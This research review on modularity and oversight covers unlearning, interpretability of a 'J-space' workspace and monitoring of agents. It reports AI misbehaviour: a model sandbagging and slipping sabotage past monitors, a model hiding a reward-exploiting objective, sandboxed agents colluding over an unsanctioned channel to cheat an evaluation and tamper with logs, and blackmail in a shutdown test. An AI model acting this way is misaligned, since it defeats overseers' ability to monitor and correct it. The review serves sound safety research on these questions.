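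Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survives fine-tuning. Over 250 million tokens of further training, Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, whereas with RMU alone it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they put the copies back before this training and deleted them afterwards, so the copies could absorb whatever the model relearned. The result is therefore relevant to a developer who trains a model further before releasing it, but not to someone who downloads the released model and fine-tunes it, because that person has no copies to delete.

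### Do separate blocks specialise by themselves?

A mixture-of-experts model already consists of separate blocks, but this doesn't give each block its own function. As a control, Jin and colleagues deleted eight of the 256 original experts at random from every layer of Intern-S2, leaving the copies in place. The score on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.4% to 78.9%. This confirms that the copies were special. It also suggests that a few ordinary experts are easy to replace, which we would not expect if each had its own function.

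Assigning the experts by hand doesn't guarantee separate functions either. In an architecture called DEMix, each subject has its own expert and the experts have no shared core. Cloud and colleagues gave one expert the labelled forest stories and another expert everything else. Unless every forest story had a label, removing the forest expert made the model better at forest stories. The other expert had seen far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories. Roland and colleagues also found that DEMix performs badly when one subject has much less text than the rest, because each expert has to learn basic grammar from its own text.

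Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman studied the same question in small recurrent networks in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025). Separate structure guaranteed separate function only when the separation was extreme. Specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were separable, and it was more likely when the network's resources were tight. Soligo and colleagues' grid games meet both conditions, since the axes are separable and the penalty makes connections scarce. Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changed over time as information flowed between the blocks, so an ablation could look selective at one step but not a few steps later.

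### Programs with replaceable parts

Programmers of robots and game characters often avoid the problem by writing the top level of the controller themselves, as a behaviour tree. Each node is a small program that other nodes can call, and it returns success, failure or running. A "sequence" node calls its children in order until one fails, while a "fallback" node does so until one succeeds. Both also stop at a child that is still running.

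A delivery robot might have a fallback node with two children. The first is a sequence that checks whether the battery is below 15% and, if so, drives the robot to the charger. The second delivers the parcel. While the battery is above that level, the check fails, so the first child fails and the robot delivers the parcel. The tree repeats these calls many times a second, so the robot heads for the charger soon after its battery drops below 15%.

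The tree is designed so that a programmer can replace the part that drives to the charger without editing any other part, because the rest of the tree uses only that part's three signals. This also makes checking easier. Suppose engineers have proved that the robot never runs flat, assuming only that driving to the charger takes at most 10% of the battery. If a new route planner meets this limit, the proof still holds, and nobody has to check the whole tree again.

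But the signals alone are not enough for this. A planner that sometimes used 18% of the battery would send the same three signals and leave the robot stranded. Parts of the tree also affect each other through the world, for example if the new planner leaves the robot facing a wall when it next has to deliver. So engineers must also check the state in which each part leaves the robot.

A narrow interface can also reduce performance. If the battery drops to 14% when the robot is ten metres from the customer, the robot turns round, although it could easily have finished the delivery first. A controller that used both distance and battery level to decide would do better. The programmer could give the battery check access to the distance, but then a change to the delivery part might also require a change to the check.

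### When parts share a learning signal

The parts of a behaviour tree stay separate because only the programmer changes them. If the parts learn, each update may change several at once. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a kitchen where one cook heats tortillas, another adds meat and a third wraps the burritos. When bad meat makes customers ill, their reviews should change what the second cook does. If the reviews also discourage the other two cooks, they may stop doing things they were doing well.

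Chang and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic modularity. A system has static modularity if its functions are independent at one moment, meaning that knowing the code of one doesn't help to write a shorter description of another. It has dynamic modularity if the updated functions are independent, given the functions before the update and a record of what happened. They prove that a learning system keeps dynamic modularity at every update if and only if its functions start out independent and its learning signals are also independent, given the same information.

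Nobody can compute this kind of independence in general, so the paper instead uses a test on a diagram of the learning algorithm. The diagram shows which quantities the algorithm uses to calculate each update. The algorithm passes if the record and the previous functions block every path between one update and another. For example, it fails if a hidden quantity feeds into two updates.

| Learning method | Quantity that the updates share | Passes the test? |
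|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | The total used to turn scores into probabilities | No |
| Temporal difference over several steps | A sum of estimated rewards | No |
| Temporal difference over one step | None, unless two steps lead to the same state | Yes, if the sequence has no such cycle |

Suppose an agent can take actions A, B or C, each with probability 1/3, and it chooses A and gets a reward of 1. A basic policy-gradient method raises the score for A by 2/3 of the learning rate and lowers the scores for B and C by 1/3 of the learning rate each. A one-step temporal-difference method instead estimates the value of each action. It moves its estimate for A toward the reward plus the best estimate for the next state, and leaves the estimates for B and C unchanged.

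To have dynamic modularity, an algorithm must pass this test and its functions must have separate parameters. Q-learning with a table of values qualifies, but the popular DQN algorithm doesn't because its actions share the weights of one network. For larger problems, Chang and colleagues knew of only one published method that qualified, the cloned Vickrey society, in which a separate function for each action bids for the right to act. They note that other one-step methods would qualify if each action had its own network.

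To test whether this matters, they trained agents on a short sequence of decisions and then changed the task so that only one decision had to change. The bidding method and PPO, a common policy-gradient method, had learned the original task about equally fast. When only the last of three decisions had to change, the bidding method adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO. Giving PPO a separate network for each action was not enough to match the bidding method. This version still adapted more slowly, unlearning the first two decisions, which had been correct, and then having to relearn them.

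In another experiment, the agents learned one task, then a second, and then returned to the first. The bidding method recovered more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well. Separate parameters therefore seem to have mattered more here than independent learning signals, though the tasks were tiny and the bidding method differs from PPO in other ways. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that the independence holds only within a single update. Over many updates, each function learns from values that the others helped to produce, so the functions gradually become dependent on one another.

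Gradient routing shows that independent updates aren't always what a developer wants. In the example with weights a and b, both weights learn from the same error on unlabelled hazardous examples, so they fail Chang and colleagues' test. But absorption depends on that shared error. If a had its own learning signal that didn't depend on how much of the answer b supplied, a would learn the hazardous ability in full, and removing b would not remove that ability.

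## What can an overseer do with modules, and where does checking parts fail?

Gradient routing gives developers a part they can delete. An overseer may also want a part to watch, or a set of parts to check one by one instead of testing the whole system. Each use depends on a different property.

Reading a part works if the information the overseer cares about has to pass through it. If the information can take another route, the part may look harmless while the system does harm. Changing a part works if the effect is selective and lasting. An overseer can approve a whole system by checking each part separately if the parts can affect one another only within known limits.

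A system may suit one of these uses and not another. For example, if all of a company's letters pass through one post room, the post room is a good place to read them. But closing it to stop one kind of letter would stop all the others too.

### A workspace of unspoken words

Some neuroscientists think the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. This is called global workspace theory. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar workspace in Anthropic's Claude models.

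Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score at each layer. Leaving out a normalisation step, the scores are:

scores = U J h

Here h is the activity at one layer, J is the average effect of a small change in h on activity at the final layer, and U converts that final activity into a score for each token. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later positions in the text. A high score for "spider" therefore means the activity tends to make the model output "spider" at some point, even if not as the next token.

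Each token also has a direction in the layer's activity that raises that token's score. The "J-space" is the activity that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can combine to form at one time. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" without writing it. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. So the J-space can carry the hidden step, but the model might also have a route for it outside the J-space.

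Gurnee and colleagues tested this by finding a second representation of each hidden step without the lens, from the model's average activity on prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a J-space part, with roughly 10–15% of its variation, and a remainder. Then they swapped each part for the matching part of another concept, using 90 prompts:

| What they swapped | How often the answer changed to match |
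|---|---|
| Lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the hidden step's J-space values clamped | 6% |

The remainder changes some answers, but mostly because later layers write its information back into the J-space. Clamping the J-space to its values from an undisturbed run prevents this. This test gives good evidence that the information usually has to pass through the J-space to affect the answer, whereas an ordinary probe would have shown only that the information was present somewhere.

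In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the results on a model whose weights are public. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's workspace, point out that the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model, whereas they expect the brain's workspace to have dedicated neurons. So an overseer can't isolate the J-space by picking out units, though they can still read it.

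### What the workspace leaves out

Some functions bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model various tasks involving passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space affected only some of them. After the swap, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it.

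In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. It did this without any numbers appearing in the lens. An overseer could therefore worry about a word that has no effect on what the model does, or miss information that the model is using.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model needs the J-space to pass an intermediate result to whichever function the context requires, but not for routine processing. They can't yet predict which tasks need it, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it. This is a serious limitation, because a behaviour that an overseer can read today could become routine with more training and bypass the J-space.

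They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" kept appearing in the lens, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew what to look for. An overseer who didn't would have had to pick those two words out of a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

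### Reading the chain of thought

An overseer can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This works best when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps.

Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that written steps and the J-space serve the same function. When they suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, the model's score on maths problems fell much further when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working.

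Capable models can still do several steps without writing them out. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" correctly with no written working, while the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Each step takes up some layers, so only a limited number of steps fit into one forward pass. To do a longer chain of steps, the model has to use the text, either openly or in disguise.

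OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the chain of thought has become less reliable for monitoring. Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In testing, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors too. In most of these cases OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so the results don't show how likely it is to do so without being told.

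OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible, but more tasks will fall into this group if models learn to do more steps silently. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline doesn't seem to affect only short outputs.

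In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be. But if the flags depend partly on what a model reveals in its chain of thought, a model that reveals less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activity through the same layers more than once before producing a token. This leaves room for more silent steps. The safety experts Fortune cites worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to push for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

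### Changing a part that many functions use

The J-space is useful to read because many functions depend on it, but this also makes selective changes harder. In prompts about France, swapping "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent, so this swap can't be used to change the capital alone. Across 16 questions of this kind, about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps changed 76 of 192 answers as predicted, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

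Suppressing the most active directions separates routine processing from flexible reasoning. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on problems with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero. However, an overseer usually wants to separate one piece of flexible reasoning from another, such as planning a fraud from planning a holiday, and both may use the same workspace.

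Narrower changes are possible. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted a model partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it without asking for any reflection. One benchmark measured whether it would admit that an earlier result was a fabrication, and another measured whether it would follow a hidden instruction to deceive users. To find out how the training worked, they also removed the J-space directions for words related to ethics and reflection. Lower scores mean less dishonesty:

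| Benchmark | Original model | After training | Original, directions removed | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated result | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the fabrication benchmark, removing the directions undid nearly all of the improvement. On the other benchmark, it also made the original model worse, so we should compare the last two columns. They differ by 0.25, about three-quarters of the original gap of 0.33. Most of the improvement on that benchmark therefore seems to come from something other than the removed directions.

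Both benchmarks measure honesty, so they can't reveal unwanted changes to other abilities. An overseer would also need to test separately whether the effect lasts, because further training can restore what an earlier edit removed, and a persistent agent can pick up an old preference again from its notes.

### A planner made of parts that do not plan

Even if an overseer can read every part of a system, the parts may do something together that none of them does alone. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of automating a chief executive's long-term planning. One component predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings, and another generates plans that should score well. A third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

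Together, these components try to increase earnings by acceptable means, though none of them does so alone. The combination has what Carlsmith calls agentic planning, meaning that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. An inspector who checked each of the four components would correctly find that none is an agent, but would be wrong to conclude that the system isn't one.

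The planning in this example is intentional. Carlsmith also thinks that modules interacting in complex enough ways could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed.

Checking components separately can mislead an overseer. Suppose the legality checker catches 99% of illegal plans, which sounds good enough to approve. The generator produces 1,000 plans, and the 100 most profitable are illegal. The company adopts the most profitable plan that passes the checker, so it will adopt an illegal plan if the checker misses even one. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

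The 99% figure is correct, but the generator gives the checker a hundred chances to fail. As with interacting attention heads, we can't predict the combined result from one component's score. Limiting the interaction would reduce the risk, to about 3% if the search had to stop after three illegal plans.

Carlsmith sees modularity as an opportunity for oversight, because people can take over some sub-tasks. For example, a lawyer could replace the legality checker. He adds that this makes no difference unless the person's work meaningfully constrains what the whole system does. If the lawyer also missed 1% of illegal plans, and the company responded to each rejection by submitting the next most profitable plan, the risk would still be 63%.

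He also expects pressure to automate the remaining human tasks as AI systems get faster. A lawyer spending ten minutes on each plan would need about 167 hours to review all 1,000, roughly a month of full-time work.

### Agents designed as competing modules

If interactions between modules cause the trouble, a designer could try to use them to fix it. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes an agent with five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. A matrix sets how strongly each module supports or restrains the others. If the agent made up a plausible answer, the knowledge module would detect a conflict with its stored facts, and the modules responsible would receive fewer resources in later rounds. Over time, honesty should become the strategy that loses the modules the fewest resources.

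People would still choose the modules, set the initial matrix and watch how the balance changed. They would step in if, for example, the rules module's share of resources fell close to zero. Chai regards this as a complement to training on human feedback.

The paper offers an argument and an analogy with economic institutions, but no experiments, and relies on four companion manuscripts for the details. According to Chai, the matrix in one of these manuscripts changed during learning to suit the task. This is a problem for approval, because an overseer who checked the matrix at launch would know only the interactions' starting strengths.

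Calling a module "rules" doesn't guarantee that it will enforce any, just as having separate blocks didn't guarantee separate functions in Béna and Goodman's networks. The rules module could keep its share of resources but stop restraining anything, and an overseer who watched only the shares would not notice. Chai accepts that the modules might also settle into a stable but useless arrangement, for example one that produces bland answers to avoid every penalty.

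Behaviour trees, such as the delivery robot's, provide better evidence than Chai's design that overseers can approve a system part by part. Engineers can test a replacement part of a behaviour tree against a fixed limit, whereas Chai's design has no comparable limits that they could check. However, the evidence from behaviour trees comes from much simpler controllers.

### Isolated agents that exchanged messages

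In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research and published its findings in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises them. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned channel, despite running in separate sandboxes meant to keep them apart. Within four hours they had a general way to cheat on the evaluation, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

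*Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account, reports that the traffic included more than 70,000 messages and files and that 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. According to beSpacific's copy (2026) of METR's text, three investigators spent a total of only six days at OpenAI and focused on one week in July.

The assumption that failed here was that the agents did not affect one another. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding some forbidden shortcut. If 1,200 agents are isolated, an average of 1.2 will find it. If they share a message board, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and then all 1,200 can use it. Sharing raises the average number of agents with the shortcut to about 840, although no agent has become more capable by itself. A hundred separate tests of a single agent would probably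 have missed the shortcut.

The agents also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt. An overseer who relies on a log assumes that it is separate from the agents, so that they can't alter it, and someone has to test that assumption too.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI has dropped a different assumption, that an overseer can judge each action by itself. Its *Safety overview* describes "universal monitoring of full trajectories", meaning an agent's complete sequence of reasoning and actions on a task, for internal use of Astra and similar models. OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run Astra with tools, and says that this takes significant computing power.

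Checking an agent's actions together can be worth the extra work. Suppose an office agent may spend up to £500 without approval, and it makes ten payments of £450 to the same supplier. Each payment passes the check, but together they come to £4,500 spent without approval, which a monitor can detect only by looking at all of them.

Checking a longer record can still miss problems that extend beyond it. If the agent makes one payment per session and keeps a note of what to do next, each session's trajectory contains only one acceptable payment. The same is true of each agent's trajectory if ten agents make one payment each. The agents in METR's investigation had separate sandboxes, but a monitor that examined each agent's trajectory alone could have missed how their work fitted together. An overseer therefore has to combine records from all sessions and agents that can influence one another.

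### Should oversight look at parts or at the whole?

These cases seem to favour judging a system by what it does as a whole. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) argue that trustworthiness in critical fields can't be a fixed property of a model or an isolated component. In a group of agents, a small error by one can spread as the others act on it. They say safety evaluation has moved from probing a model's internal representations towards assessing entire trajectories, and they want evaluators to test both each agent's reliability and how agents communicate and delegate.

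A test of the whole system includes the interactions even if nobody has identified the right parts, but someone still has to decide where the system ends. The OpenAI system that mattered contained about 1,200 agents, yet a test of one agent with all its tools might have seemed like a whole-system test.

A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in a fictional scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test.

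The researchers then removed 28 J-space directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "testing". Afterwards, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. The removal may have had other effects, since a model without the "fake" direction could be worse at spotting deception in general. Even so, an overseer who saw only the original runs would have had no sign of the blackmail.

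Whole-system behaviour is the better basis for approval because harmful interactions show up there even if no one predicted them. Overseers still need access to parts to choose what to test. In the blackmail study, the researchers changed a part and measured the effect on the whole model's behaviour. OpenAI draws a related lesson from Astra, that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

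The tests below follow from the cases above, and all of them are harder to pass than a check of one part by itself:

| Use | Required property | Best available test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a part | The relevant information has to pass through it | Clamp the part, change the information elsewhere, and check that behaviour stays the same |
| Changing a part | The effect is selective and lasting | Measure other functions after the change, then repeat the tests after further training and after many sessions with the agent's original notes |
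| Approving a whole from its parts | The parts affect one another only within known limits | Run the parts together at the scale of real use, search for ways to break the limits, and compare the results with what the separate checks predicted |
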